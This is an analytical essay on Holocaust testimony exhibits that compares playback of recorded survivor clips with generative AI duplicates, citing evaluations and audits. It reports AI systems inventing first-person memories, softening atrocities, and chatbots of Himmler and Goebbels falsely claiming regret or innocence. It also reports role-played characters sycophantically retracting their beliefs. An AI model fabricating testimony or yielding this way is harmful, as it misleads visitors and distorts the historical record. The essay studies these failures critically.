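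A defender of generation could answer that a new sentence doesn't alter any recording. That satisfies the literal promise, which covers the answers survivors gave. But the foundation says it designed its methods "to preserve the integrity of the interviewee's voice", and a synthetic copy of that voice saying other things is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Kozlovski and Makhortykh, who want museums to experiment with generation, call it a "crucial departure" from these commitments and ask whether the result should still count as testimony. The promise is a strong reason to leave existing interviews alone, but it doesn't bind a museum that offers a new witness different terms, or a family that never promised anything.

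Holocaust deniers look for errors in survivors' accounts, and a museum that uses a generative system gives them material, because the system can add errors that no survivor made. The Times of Israel's *Resurrection or distortion?* quotes a UNESCO paper that warns of falsehoods entering the record and of "the gradual erosion of public trust in authentic records". Generated speech can also distort history when no deniers are involved. Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe a chatbot of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, which told a user that his actions "went much further than I intended" and that he had come to regret them.

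Deniers already attack genuine testimony, and anyone can now make fake testimony without a museum's help. A museum that only retrieves can't prevent that, but it can answer an accusation of fakery by producing the recording. A museum that mixes clips and generated speech in one voice must first establish which of the two the visitor heard. That is a disadvantage, though we can only predict how much it would damage public trust. The argument is also weaker against generated text that a museum keeps visibly separate from the testimony.

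### What generation could add

The best argument for generation concerns the witnesses whom visitors never meet. Interactive interviews require people who lived long enough to sit for them, so most of those people were children or teenagers during the Holocaust. Kozlovski and Makhortykh name two older survivors, the writer Primo Levi and the historian Joseph Wulf, who shaped how earlier decades remembered it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

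1. Visitors should be able to encounter older witnesses, whose accounts differ markedly from those of younger ones.
2. Many of these witnesses left rich written testimony but never gave an interactive interview.
3. Generative AI can present their writing in a more engaging form.
4. So museums have a good reason to use it.

The first two premises are convincing. The third doesn't require new words, though, because software could quote Levi as Fred-bot quotes Fred Kurzweil, and read the passages aloud in a synthetic voice. New sentences are necessary only when visitors want something his books don't contain, or short, chatty answers he didn't write.

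Follow-up questions are a more direct reason to let the AI compose answers. A visitor can't interrupt a clip to ask what a word means, and the recording may not contain the detail they want. Kozlovski and Makhortykh argue that a model could answer such questions, add facts about the Holocaust that the witness never discussed, and give fewer irrelevant replies. These are real benefits, but when a visitor asks what a ghetto was, the correct explanation doesn't have to come from the survivor. A separate guide with a different voice could give it.

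Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider having the duplicate refer to the survivor in the third person ("Eva mentioned"), but fear that this would make the conversation less immersive. They suggest instead that it say "I" when quoting and begin anything other than a quotation with a disclaimer. In their example, Kor's duplicate begins, "Although I did not work as a Sonderkommando", then reports what someone else said. (The Sonderkommando were prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers and crematoria.) But the disclaimer is itself a new first-person statement about Kor's life. Unless she said it, it is invented testimony, even if it is accurate. The main advantage of the first person over a guide is immersion, so the case for using it depends on how much visitors gain from that.

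A bolder use would be to create duplicates of people who were murdered and left no testimony. The model would have to build their words from survivors' accounts, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh themselves question whether this could be justified. The Nazis also destroyed what these people would have said, and a fluent duplicate would hide that loss from visitors.

### Five conditions and three people

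Danaher and Nyholm have proposed a general test for what they call digital duplicates, meaning partial and at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. It says that making and using one is permissible if:

- the person gives informed consent, both to its creation and to its continuing use;
- it has at least some positive value;
- people who deal with it know that it is a duplicate;
- someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks;
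- nothing about the situation calls for the real person to be present.

The five conditions are meant to be jointly sufficient, so a duplicate that meets them all is permissible, but one that fails a condition may still be permissible for some other reason. The table applies the conditions to a system that composes new sentences for three kinds of people.

| Condition | Survivor who has died | Long-dead politician | Living expert who approves the system |
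|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Doubtful, if the survivor agreed only to playback | Impossible to obtain, but may have lapsed with time | Met, if the expert can test the system and withdraw |
| Positive value | Met | Met | Met |
| Transparency | Partly met: visitors know it is a machine, but may not know which sentences are the survivor's | Partly met, for the same reason | Met, if users know which answers the expert has checked |
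| Risk reduction | Hard: nobody can correct an invented memory | Easier: historians can check policies and public acts | Easiest: the expert can correct mistakes |
| Real person not needed | Disputed | Met | Depends: fine for general information, doubtful for telling someone they have cancer |

Kozlovski and Makhortykh find that a survivor's duplicate meets the last condition, because the debate becomes more theoretical as the last survivors die. This answers people who would rather visitors met a living survivor. It doesn't answer an objection they mention in the same passage, that only someone who experienced the events can testify to them, which would apply equally after the last survivors have died.

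The consent condition gives odd results for the dead. Danaher and Nyholm think a person's say over their own likeness weakens after death, and they would require consent for about 70 years, a figure they borrow from copyright law and admit may not be ideal. For Theodore Roosevelt, who died in 1919, that period ended in 1989. Nixon's lasts until 2064, although they would consider exceptions for research on public figures. Levi, the leading example for generation, died in 1987 and so is off limits until 2057. Anne Frank died in 1945, so the chatbot that made up her feelings about Auschwitz no longer needed anyone's consent after 2015.

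The fault in the Frank chatbot must therefore be the harm it does or the fact that nobody vouched for its words. Danaher (2024) writes in *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates* that the risks of duplicates are significant and hard to mitigate. Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) start from those risks in *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*. Their framework is based on harm and proportionality, and the weight it gives to permission, transparency and authenticity varies from one use to another. This fits the three cases better than a fixed list of requirements does. Inventing a remark about bears for Roosevelt does little damage, but inventing a survivor's remark about a guard could damage the record of a crime.

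The case for giving a real person new words is strongest for a living expert, but approving a system is not the same as approving its answers. A doctor who tests her AI duplicate for a week and then signs a form has consented to the duplicate. She has vouched for what it tells a patient the next month only if she reads the answer first or agrees to take responsibility for it unread. Doctors already accept similar responsibility when they supervise trainees. This is reasonable for advice, because a doctor can judge whether an answer is sound no matter who wrote it.

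### Playback is constructed too

The arguments for retrieval can make a recorded survivor sound like an untouched source, which critics deny:

1. Generation is objectionable because people and software other than the witness shape what the witness seems to say.
2. They shape it in playback systems as well.
3. So playback has no special claim to be authentic.

Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. Oral historians traditionally asked guiding questions and otherwise let survivors lead, according to Real Life's *Speaking for the Past*. Dimensions in Testimony instead puts about 1,000 questions to each survivor. The New Inquiry's *One or Many Directions* points out that the resulting story depends on which lines of questioning the interviewer pursues, and nobody can pursue new ones after the survivor dies. The exhibit leaves out the interviewer's questions, an algorithm picks the clips,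 and their order depends on visitors' interests. Gutter had to wear identical clothes throughout filming so that clips from different days would match. Papier calls the result "programmed or directed testimony" and notes that the interface keeps visitors from realising that they are using an archive.

Todd Presner, who studies digital methods at the University of California, Los Angeles, has written about what such mediation requires of viewers. *The Ethics of the Algorithm* (Presner, 2014) describes a duty to listen, by which the viewer becomes a secondary witness and carries the survivor's story forward. His later book, *Ethics of the Algorithm*, deals with AI-driven testimonies, which its publisher says offer an experience "that seems to replicate an actual conversation". An interactive exhibit can make the duty to listen harder to fulfil. A visitor who asks Gutter only about food and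 football may never learn that he had a sister, whereas someone watching a two-hour interview hears what the survivor thought important.

A museum that says "these are the survivor's own words" is right about each clip but leaves out much about the conversation. Pearl's argument is also somewhat weaker here, because the survivor chose the words of each answer but not the order of the answers, and often not the subject.

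The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the first premise leaves out the main objection to generation. Interviewers, editors and translators have always shaped testimony, but they were shaping something a witness had said. A badly chosen clip can give a visitor a false belief, as "No, never" does, but anyone can find the original question in the recording and see the mistake. An invented memory has no original to check it against. The Times of Israel quotes Presner as saying that the issue for him is "authenticity, accuracy, and digital provenance", and a clip's clearest advantage is its provenance.

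That advantage is of little use to visitors who can't see where a clip came from. Displaying the interviewer's question would help, though it would weaken the illusion of conversation. The USC Shoah Foundation relies on later corrections, with staff reviewing the logs and linking questions to better clips. These corrections take days or weeks, too late for the visitor who heard the wrong answer.

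## Tests of systems that play back recorded answers

A visitor may not get a proper answer for two reasons. The archive may hold no suitable clip, which is a *coverage failure*, or the software may not play a suitable clip that the archive does hold, which is a *selection failure*. More filming helps with coverage failures, and better software helps with selection failures. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) measured both while building the first full system in Dimensions in Testimony, which plays Pinchas Gutter's recorded answers.

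### Two rounds of filming

*How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?*, by Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, describes how the team made Gutter's archive. The team could afford only two rounds of filming, since each meant hiring specialists and bringing Gutter from Toronto to a studio in Los Angeles, so they tried to find out beforehand what visitors would ask.

The tests began in late 2013 with questions on paper. Heather Maio, who had 20 years of experience in the field, drafted a list, asked historians, trauma specialists and museum educators to add to it, and cut the expanded list to 99 questions. At a commemoration in New Jersey, an audience of mostly students watched a film about Gutter and wrote 746 questions on cards. The team also wrote prompts for stories it knew Gutter told, because a good story often answers questions nobody thought to list.

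The first round took five days in March 2014. Gutter isn't an actor and couldn't deliver prepared lines naturally, so he answered an interviewer. Stephen Smith, who then ran the USC Shoah Foundation, asked most of the questions because he and Gutter had known each other for years. But Gutter might skip over things that Smith knew and a museum visitor wouldn't, so a stranger interviewed him in some sessions and children as young as eight did in others.

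Fallback replies were the hardest clips to get. Gutter sometimes said he didn't know, but not often enough or in enough different ways. The interviewers had to ask him to repeat things, or tell him not to answer questions directly and then ask them. A visitor who hears Gutter sidestep a question may therefore be hearing him follow an instruction. Pearl's argument that a witness's silence is part of the testimony doesn't apply to such silences.

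The team cut the footage into 1,420 clips, the shortest a bare "yes" or "no" and the longest several minutes.

### The hidden operators

Next, the team needed questions from people in conversation with Gutter, but it had no software yet to choose his replies. In June and July 2014, human operators chose them instead. About 120 participants talked to Gutter on a screen at a museum, a middle school, a university and the researchers' own institute. The operators listened from behind a black curtain or the back of the classroom and picked from 1,251 clips, laid out as buttons on 16 screens. They usually worked at least two at a time to keep up with the conversation.

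The participants addressed 1,294 remarks to Gutter. Two annotators then searched, without time pressure, for a clip that answered each one. They found a direct answer for 58 percent and none for 29 percent. They never annotated most of the rest, which is why Artstein and colleagues write "at least 58%". Excluding the unannotated remarks, the figure is about 66 percent. This measures how many remarks the archive could have answered. The operators, who had only seconds to choose a clip, may have done worse.

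The question lists had predicted these conversations rather poorly. The clips answered 74 percent of the experts' 99 questions, but only 29 percent of a sample of 738 remarks from the trial were equivalent to a question on that list. Another 29 percent were goodbyes, thanks and comments rather than questions. Many participants wanted to hear about Gutter's children, his work and his life today, subjects that the planners of the Holocaust interview had underrated. Four people asked, in the same words, "Where do you live now?" He had mentioned this in passing but had never recorded it as an answer.

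Gutter returned for two days in August 2014 to record missing answers. The team asked him every question that more than one participant had raised, along with questions raised only once that seemed important. A child asked the most naive questions so that Gutter's replies would be sincere.

Some questions were deliberately left without recorded answers. For example, Gutter describes how guards made prisoners carry heavy stones, and one participant asked what the purpose of that was. Hardly anyone would ask this without having heard that clip, and every clip prompts its own follow-up questions, so nobody could film answers to them all. The argument for generation is strongest for these questions. Other questions had no recorded answer because no one in the trial had asked them. At a demonstration that summer, for instance, two people independently asked where in Poland Łódź is.

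Artstein and colleagues expected that 20 to 30 percent of remarks would still have no direct answer after the second round. Later papers report much higher coverage. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) reports coverage of over 95 percent of the intended audience's questions, up from less than 70 percent after the first round. *New Dimensions in Testimony* (Traum and colleagues) also reports 95 percent coverage, from more than 1,700 statements, for both individual museum visitors and school groups.

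The evidence for the 95 percent figure is thin. Both reports credit it to Artstein and colleagues, whose paper contains only the forecast, and neither explains who measured it or what they counted. The figure could still be right, because the second round of filming targeted the most common gaps. But it applies to only one man. The team prompted him for over 2,000 contributions in two rounds of filming and ran a trial with about 120 people in between, and few families could do anything similar for a grandfather.

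### How the software chooses

The automated system that replaced the operators uses a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to match each question to an answer. The team trained it on 6,947 questions from the interviews, the operator trial and later tests, which they had linked by hand to suitable clips.

The classifier learns which answer words tend to go with which question words, so it can pick a good clip that shares no words with the question. Suppose several training questions about being scared are paired with the harbour pilot's clip about the collision. The classifier learns that "scared" in a question makes "frightened", "engines" and "deckhand" more likely in the answer. When a visitor asks a new question, the classifier predicts the likely answer words and ranks every clip by how closely its words fit the prediction.

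This method handles unusual phrasing well, even when the speech recogniser gets a word or two wrong. But it treats a question as a collection of single words and ignores their order, so the classifier can't tell "Did you warn the deckhand?" from "Did the deckhand warn you?"

During training, the program also sets a confidence threshold that balances wrong clips let through against good clips blocked. If no clip reaches the threshold, Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question. If the program still finds no match, he says that he doesn't know, then that he can't answer, then suggests another topic, and at the fifth failure he tells a story of his own.

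Traum and colleagues tested the classifier on 400 questions people had asked the system in late 2014. They chose only questions that had a suitable clip in the archive, including clips that answered indirectly or contained irrelevant material. The results depended on how strict the threshold was.

| Fallback replies | Wrong clips | Suitable clips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14–16% | 64–66% |
| 30% | 10–11% | just under 60% |

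The system answered 60 to 66 percent of the questions appropriately and made errors on 10 to 16 percent. The rest drew indirect or off-topic replies. With ten more fallback replies per hundred questions, visitors would hear about five fewer wrong clips but also about five fewer good ones. At the setting with fewer fallback replies, between a sixth and a fifth of the clips played as answers were wrong.

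The choice of training questions affected the classifier's accuracy more than speech recognition errors did. Adding questions that real users had asked cut errors by about a third compared with using only the interviewers' questions, and performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of data. Google's speech recogniser turned "hello Pinchas" into "hello pinterest" and "where is Lodz" into "where is lunch", but the classifier's error rate was only one to three percentage points higher with the recogniser's output than with perfect transcripts.

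### Which kind of failure dominated

The system failed to play a suitable clip for 34 to 40 percent of the 400 test questions. Every question had a suitable clip, so these were selection failures. Applying this rate to the different coverage figures gives a rough idea of what would happen to 100 questions.

| State of the archive | No suitable clip exists | A suitable clip exists but doesn't play |
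|---|---|---|
| After the first round (66% covered) | 34 | 22–26 |
| After the second round, as forecast (70–80% covered) | 20–30 | 24–32 |
| After the second round, as reported (95% covered) | 5 | 32–38 |

These estimates assume that the classifier would do equally well with each archive, which nobody tested. But the search was probably the weakest part of the system after the second round. Selection failures outnumbered coverage failures by at least six to one in the reported figures, and the two were about equal even in the more pessimistic forecast.

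For Gutter, having a fixed set of answers seems to have been a smaller problem than finding the right one, so the argument that playback is too limited seems weaker in his case. Better search would have helped visitors more than new sentences, without anyone having to invent anything. This wouldn't be true for someone who left only a few letters.

Most of the selection failures were fallback replies rather than wrong clips. For 20 to 30 percent of the questions that Gutter could have answered, the system had him ask for a repeat or say that he didn't know. A visitor might reasonably conclude that he had never spoken about the subject. USC's newer interviews can mislead more directly, with replies such as "I wasn't asked that in my interview," which is false whenever the interviewer did ask and the software missed the clip.

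The test also left out the case that matters most to Pearl, who says the system stops when asked for something the survivor never said. Because Traum and colleagues excluded questions without a suitable clip, their results don't show how often the software stops when it should. It may stop nearly every time, or it may quite often find a clip that scores just above the threshold.

### Why the designers preferred a non-answer

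Traum and colleagues rank a good clip above a fallback reply, and a fallback reply above a wrong clip. How many good answers to give up for fewer errors depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. A fallback reply helps mainly because the visitor notices the failure and can try again. In a museum test in Illinois, the speech recogniser heard "Have you ever met Hitler?" as "mermaid Hitler". The system played a clip of Gutter asking for a repeat. The visitor rephrased the question, and the system played a clip in which Gutter explained why a little Jewish boy in Poland had no chance of meeting Hitler.

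A wrong clip may give no such signal. Traum and colleagues note, as reassurance, that even the incorrect answers were mostly on a related topic and often interesting in their own right. This probably makes the conversation more pleasant, but a visitor who asks about one camp may well not notice that the answer is about another, whereas an answer about football would be easy to spot.

The designers made similar choices in editing the video. They kept Gutter's answers whole, including the long pauses. They joined the clips with half-second dissolves rather than using 3D animation to adjust his posture, clothes and even facial expression so that one clip flowed into the next. The dissolves are easier to notice, and the designers chose them to show where each answer ends and to make clear that every frame comes from the original interview.

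Even a clip played whole can go out of date. When someone in the Illinois test asked Gutter his age, he replied that he was born in 1932, that it was now 2014, and that "you can make your own reckoning." The museum was running the test in 2015, but visitors could correct for the difference because he had named the year. An answer of "eighty-two" would have been wrong within months, and visitors couldn't have known that from the clip.

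### Other languages and newer software

The first interactive testimony in German did about as well as Gutter's. Kolb and Kranzlmüller (2021), in *Preserving Conversations with Contemporary Holocaust Witnesses*, tested a recording of the survivor Abba Naor, who had answered more than 1,000 questions over five days. In early 2020, 46 people questioned it for about half an hour each. The replies fitted the questions 63 percent of the time, short of the project's goal of at least 90 percent. The figure doesn't separate questions Naor had never answered from questions the software matched to the wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether more filming or better matching would have closed the gap.

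Kolb and Kranzlmüller considered synthesising the missing answers but decided against it. They thought that artificial people tended to look unreal or uncanny, and that even a convincing fake could damage the credibility of the whole testimony. Some of their participants worried that playback could also do harm, because visitors would blame a bad match on Naor himself instead of on the software.

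The German system used Google Dialogflow, a commercial tool for building chatbots, to match spoken questions to clips. The team then prepared English subtitles and an English matching system, according to LMU Munich's *Chemnitz Project 'LediT'*. The English version opened in May 2024, according to idw's *Giving Holocaust Survivors a Digital Voice in the World* (2024). The subtitles are a little less faithful to Naor's exact words because a translator chose the English, but anyone who knows German can check them against his voice on the recording.

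USC has changed how it matches questions to recorded answers. *Partner Spotlight*, an undated page from the university's Bass Lab, explains how the USC Digital Repository's Interactive Interviews work. An *embedding model* turns each recorded question and answer into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the visitor's question in the same way and plays the closest match, or a fallback reply if nothing is close enough. It can therefore match a question about an unforgettable experience with your dad to an answer about a favourite memory of your father, even though they share almost no keywords.

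Museum staff don't always describe the technology this way. An official at the Illinois Holocaust Museum calls the matching for a new interview "keyword-based, similar to Siri" in Axios' *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives* (2025). The museum developed that interview with the same USC repository, so she may have been simplifying.

Embeddings should reduce selection failures caused by the visitor's choice of words. They don't remove false matches, because a clip can be close to a question in meaning without answering it. For example, the clip "I was never afraid of the river" is very close to the question "Were you afraid on the night of the collision?" *HelloThere* (Chierici and Habash, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which a system must tell "What is your name?" apart from "What is your parent's name?"

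Their study also provides the closest available figure to a recent error rate. Twenty-six university students recorded answers about themselves, an average of 93 substantive ones each, and 64 people then questioned the recordings. The system chose clips using embeddings from the language model GPT-3, and users rated each reply out of five. When they asked by voice, they gave 68.2 percent of replies at least a three and 54.5 percent at least a four, and 14.3 percent of spoken questions got no answer. These results look no better than those of Gutter's 2015 system, but the comparison is unfair to the newer method because the archives were tiny and some users got only the first 30 videos. Many of the poor replies must therefore have been to questions that no available recording answered.

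Researchers have also used a language model behind the scenes, to train the software that picks the clips. Chen and Artstein (2024), in *Augmenting Training Data for a Virtual Character Using GPT-3.5*, worked with 1,857 responses recorded by Samantha Downey, a survivor of sexual assault. Few people had questioned the system yet, so the classifier had only the interviewers' questions to learn from. Before it learned how visitors talk, it scored 3.6 out of 100 on the F1 measure because it returned nothing for most test questions.

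Chen and Artstein had GPT-3.5 make up almost 7,000 questions that Downey's clips would answer, and the score rose to 6.7. Adding only 196 questions from real users raised it to 10.3. Many of the invented questions paraphrased the interviewer's or sounded too formal for conversation. GPT-3.5 was more useful for linking questions that people had asked another survivor, Jarett Wright, to Downey's clips, which gave a score of 10.2. None of the text it wrote reached a visitor, so an invented question could at worst cause a visitor's question to be matched to the wrong clip.

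GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would surely do better. A current model could also choose the clip directly. Given the visitor's question, the twenty best candidates and the questions that originally prompted them, it would return one identifier or none. The system would still only retrieve, and it might well detect that "No, never" was about quitting. A search found no published test of this arrangement on a recorded witness.

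The same search found no error rate for Dimensions in Testimony from 2024 to 2026, and the recent evidence is descriptive. Gamber put over a hundred questions to the recording of Renée Firestone and watched twenty other people question it. Compound questions often failed, such as who had supported Firestone in the camps when her sister wasn't with her. "Where did you grow up?" brought a long account of a happy childhood, with the name of the town near the end. At museums with larger audiences, guides reword visitors' questions to suit the software, so those sessions are weak evidence of how well it would work without a guide.

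Staff at the USC Shoah Foundation already review logs that contain the material needed for a proper measurement. For a sample of questions, they would only need to also mark whether the archive held an answer and, if not, whether the software still played a clip.

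## Audits of generated first-person accounts

A generated memory has no source recording, so auditors can check it only against other records of the person's life, and most people leave too few.

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) describes such a check on her own life. Heather Renze was the eighth employee of Evernote, a note-taking software company, and has written two memoirs. In the summer of 2025 she used ChatGPT to draft a gift book of 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year. Each entry contained a memory and a lesson drawn from it, and the average length was about 540 words.

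The models generated the entries almost freely, with very little information about Renze. They received a template, two sample entries containing some facts about her, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other writing. They may have picked up more about her from earlier messages or from their training, but she can no longer establish whether they did.

### 366 days against the record

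In July 2026, AI agents based on Claude compared the main scene in each entry with Renze's memoirs, her collected anecdotes, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and some smaller sources. They gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record corroborates the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The person or setting is real, but the scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
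| Unverified | Nothing in the record anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The entry asserts something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

Of the 366 scenes, 354 (96.7 percent) failed positive verification. The 12 that passed were mostly facts about her career or stories she had told in public for years, such as the time an interviewer at Kodak asked her how many gas stations there are in the United States.

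The most common failure was putting real people, employers and places into invented scenes, which Renze calls "grounded drift". It is easiest to see in the contradicted entries, where the record shows what really happened. In the book, Renze prepares to sail to New Zealand, when in fact she had lived on a sailboat in Mexico. She also takes an RV trip to Disney World "with the kids", though she has no children and had lived in an RV there. Three entries refer to a car accident in adulthood, but her near-fatal car accident happened in her teens.

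Errors like these are hard for an outsider to notice, since someone who knows that Renze lived on a boat will find an ocean voyage more believable. Some errors also recurred. The children appear in as many as five entries and the ocean sailing in as many as four, so a reader who compared those entries would have found them consistent on these points.

### How far to trust the figures

The record disproves only 19 of the scenes. Some of the others may have happened without leaving any trace in Renze's papers, so the share of scenes that were false may be lower than the 96.7 percent failure rate. Renze could have settled many of these from memory, but she ruled on only four points. The auditor had also flagged statements about her education as false, and she confirmed that they were true.

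The verdicts are also a language model's judgments about language models' writing. To test them, Renze had two more AI raters, from a different model family, each judge a random sample of 60 days. One agreed with the original audit on whether a scene was verified for 95 percent of the days, and the other for 98 percent. High agreement is easy to reach when almost no scenes are verified, and the rater that reached 98 percent had marked none as verified. The two samples contained four days that the original audit had called verified, and the new raters confirmed only one.

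Agreement on the four separate verdicts was only fair to moderate, at 0.39 for one rater and 0.57 for the other (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). Most disputes were over whether an entry was weak or unverified. One entry said, "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." Renze did work at Evernote, but 80-hour weeks appear nowhere in the record. The original auditor called the scene unverified and both new raters called it weak. The rubric allows either verdict.

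The weak category was the largest in all three of these ratings, but its share ranged from 43 to 82 percent. In a later test, a rater who saw only short excerpts from the record put 43 of 60 original entries in the unverified category and 16 in the weak one. The apparent rate of grounded drift therefore depends partly on how much of the record the rater sees.

The 5.2 percent figure for contradictions may be too low, because one of the new raters found six contradicted days in a sample where the original audit had found two.

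The study covers one book about one woman, Renze, who is also its author. An AI model drafted the paper, and an earlier version described the verdicts as entirely human work until an outside reviewer caught the mistake. Renze has published the date and verdict for every entry but withheld the text to avoid spreading false stories about herself. Other researchers can count the verdicts, but they can't judge the entries again without asking her for the text.

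None of this makes the book reliable, since every rater found that nearly all its scenes lacked support. But the models had hardly any of Renze's memories to work from, so the audit mainly shows that they will write a year of memories even with very little source material.

### Giving the model the record

Renze then tested whether newer models, or a model with access to her record, would do better. She had two 2026 models regenerate the same 60 days, and AI raters judged the entries with the model names hidden.

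| Entries | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without the record | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without the record | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts from the record | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

The newer models did no better without the record. No model, however capable, can work out from a quotation what happened to Renze one afternoon in 2011.

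The last row is more relevant to constrained systems. GPT-5.4 was given passages from Renze's own writing and told to use only corroborated material, invent no events or people, and say when it didn't know. It still failed on 50 of 60 days. With this sample size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 91 percent.

The system tested was a poor example of a constrained system, so this result may make such systems look much worse than they are. The search took up to six words from the day's quotation and returned the six short passages in which most of those words appeared. For a quotation about courage, the model might get several lines containing the word "courage" but no story. The model also had to fill a template that called for an anecdote, even though it was instructed not to make up a memory.

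Renze told the raters to mark an entry as unverified if it asserted nothing they could check, so if GPT-5.4 followed its instructions and admitted that it had no suitable memory, the entry would count as a failure. She doesn't report how many of the 24 unverified entries were such admissions. The 26 weak entries are better evidence of invention, since they put a real person or place into a scene that the excerpts didn't support. Some of those scenes may still be real, because the raters saw only passages that the same crude search had found.

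Zhang and colleagues got much better results with clinical guidelines, probably in large part because they asked only questions that the guidelines could answer. Many of Renze's quotations probably matched nothing in her life, so she was in effect testing the model on *archive gaps*, questions that the archive can't answer. A constrained system is most likely to invent things when asked such questions.

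Renze's remedy is to find more true anecdotes in her papers and, where none fits, to keep an entry's lesson but drop the scene. This removes the invented events, but the lesson is still an opinion that a model wrote in her name, and only she can approve it.

### Leaving out the blood

A text can also misrepresent someone by leaving something out. Jan Burzlaff, a historian at Cornell University, had ChatGPT summarise interviews that five Holocaust survivors recorded in 1995. One of them, Luisa D., was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. When Luisa was desperate with thirst, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and moistened the child's lips with the blood. ChatGPT's summary omitted this, according to *Why ChatGPT Can’t Handle Holocaust Stories*, ScienceBlog's report on Burzlaff's 2025 paper in *Rethinking History*.

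A constrained system working from such a summary might answer for Luisa D., "We had almost nothing to drink in the forest, but my mother kept me alive." I made up that sentence, but it follows from what she said. It would pass an entailment check, and an audit like Renze's would find no contradiction, but a visitor would not learn what her mother actually did.

A person summarizing under the same word limit might also have dropped the scene, and five interviews and one chatbot can't show how often this happens. Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust* quotes Burzlaff's broader conclusion that ChatGPT ignored how much the survivors suffered "on an emotional level", which is harder to test than a missing scene. But his students found that ChatGPT was good at sorting testimony under themes such as "childhood in hiding", a heading that thousands of survivors' stories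 could fit. Because only Luisa D. described the blood on her lips, a model can lose that detail as easily as Kor's unusual view of forgiveness.

A retrieval-only system might never play that clip either, but if it did, the visitor would hear the story as she told it.

Burzlaff (2026) describes a second case in *The gap between facts and understanding*. In Burzlaff's seminar, students watch a survivor's video testimony and then give the transcript to an AI tool. In one testimony, a woman described a reunion with her brother in Auschwitz. The AI noted the reunion and interpreted it as a comfort. The student who had watched the video knew that the woman had seen her brother on his way to the gas chambers.

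Burzlaff doesn't make clear whether the transcript included the brother's fate. If it did, the AI misread a plain statement. If it didn't, no system working from that transcript could have known, and the mistake was to supply a feeling instead of leaving the question open. Another student's AI tool described a survivor's tone as flat and detached, but the student had seen gestures and facial expressions that suggested otherwise. A constrained system that searches transcripts also misses these cues, but playing the video lets the viewer see them.

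The AI tools sometimes detected more than the students did. One flagged that a survivor kept saying "no question about it" at moments of intense recall. A museum could use a model to help people find such patterns in testimony without letting it speak for the witness.

### Accurate and too comforting

Presner and five members of his lab have found similar problems in what language models write about the Holocaust generally. In their essay in *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), they report that the models often describe well-documented events accurately but leave out or play down important information, though not always the same information in each answer. The models also tend to find redemption and moral lessons in atrocities, and to avoid politically charged words.

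The group calls the result "history as vibe", meaning an account that feels right but has no real grounding in evidence. Typical phrases include "humanity's darkest chapter" and "beacon of hope". Neither is exactly false, but if a model attributed "beacon of hope" to a survivor who had found no hope, it would change what she was telling people.

The essay gives no counts, so it can't show how often each problem occurs or whether newer models have improved. Human writers also like uplifting endings, and the group concedes that a film such as *Schindler's List* might produce a vibe of its own. But they think the difference is that people chose that effect and can be held responsible for it.

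Presner's lab may provide better evidence. It is tracking how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT answer questions about the Holocaust over time, and it plans to test whether pointing models to authoritative sources makes them more accurate (Brenner, 2026, *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant*). For an AI that speaks as a survivor, the lab would also need to measure tone, because a model could get every date right and still sound too hopeful.

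### Characters who give way

Chatbots that play historical figures can misrepresent those people's beliefs as well as the events of their lives. *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance, describes an app in which users could talk to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. Its answers included the false claims that he was not intentionally involved in the Holocaust and had tried to prevent violence against Jews. The UNESCO report also found that ChatGPT had invented a "Holocaust by drowning" and that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had made up quotes from witnesses.

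Another old problem is anachronism. The 1990s Einstein who discussed the fate of his own brain was anachronistic by design, but a language model can be anachronistic by accident, because its training data covers events after the character's death. Builders now usually tell the model where the character's knowledge ends. This handles obvious cases, so a model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will deny any knowledge of DNA. Models also pick up a period manner easily. Betley and colleagues found that training one on archaic bird names was enough to make it behave like someone living in the 1800s.

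It is harder to make a character keep beliefs that later turned out to be wrong. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous ether.

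The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 300 answers in each character's voice. The model stayed in character on 98 percent of questions about who it was. But when the researchers had the characters assert one of the false beliefs and then challenged them with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the characters stood by the belief only 14 percent of the time on average. Often they took it back without dropping the role.

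Chatbots' tendency to agree with people could be part of the explanation, and Kara Swisher had the same complaint about her digital twin. But the same characters stood by statements that are true today 65 percent of the time. They backed down much more often when modern evidence contradicted them, which suggests that the model's own knowledge was affecting how it played the role. If a visitor doubts Darwin about the ether and the character backs down, the visitor hears a retraction that Darwin never made.

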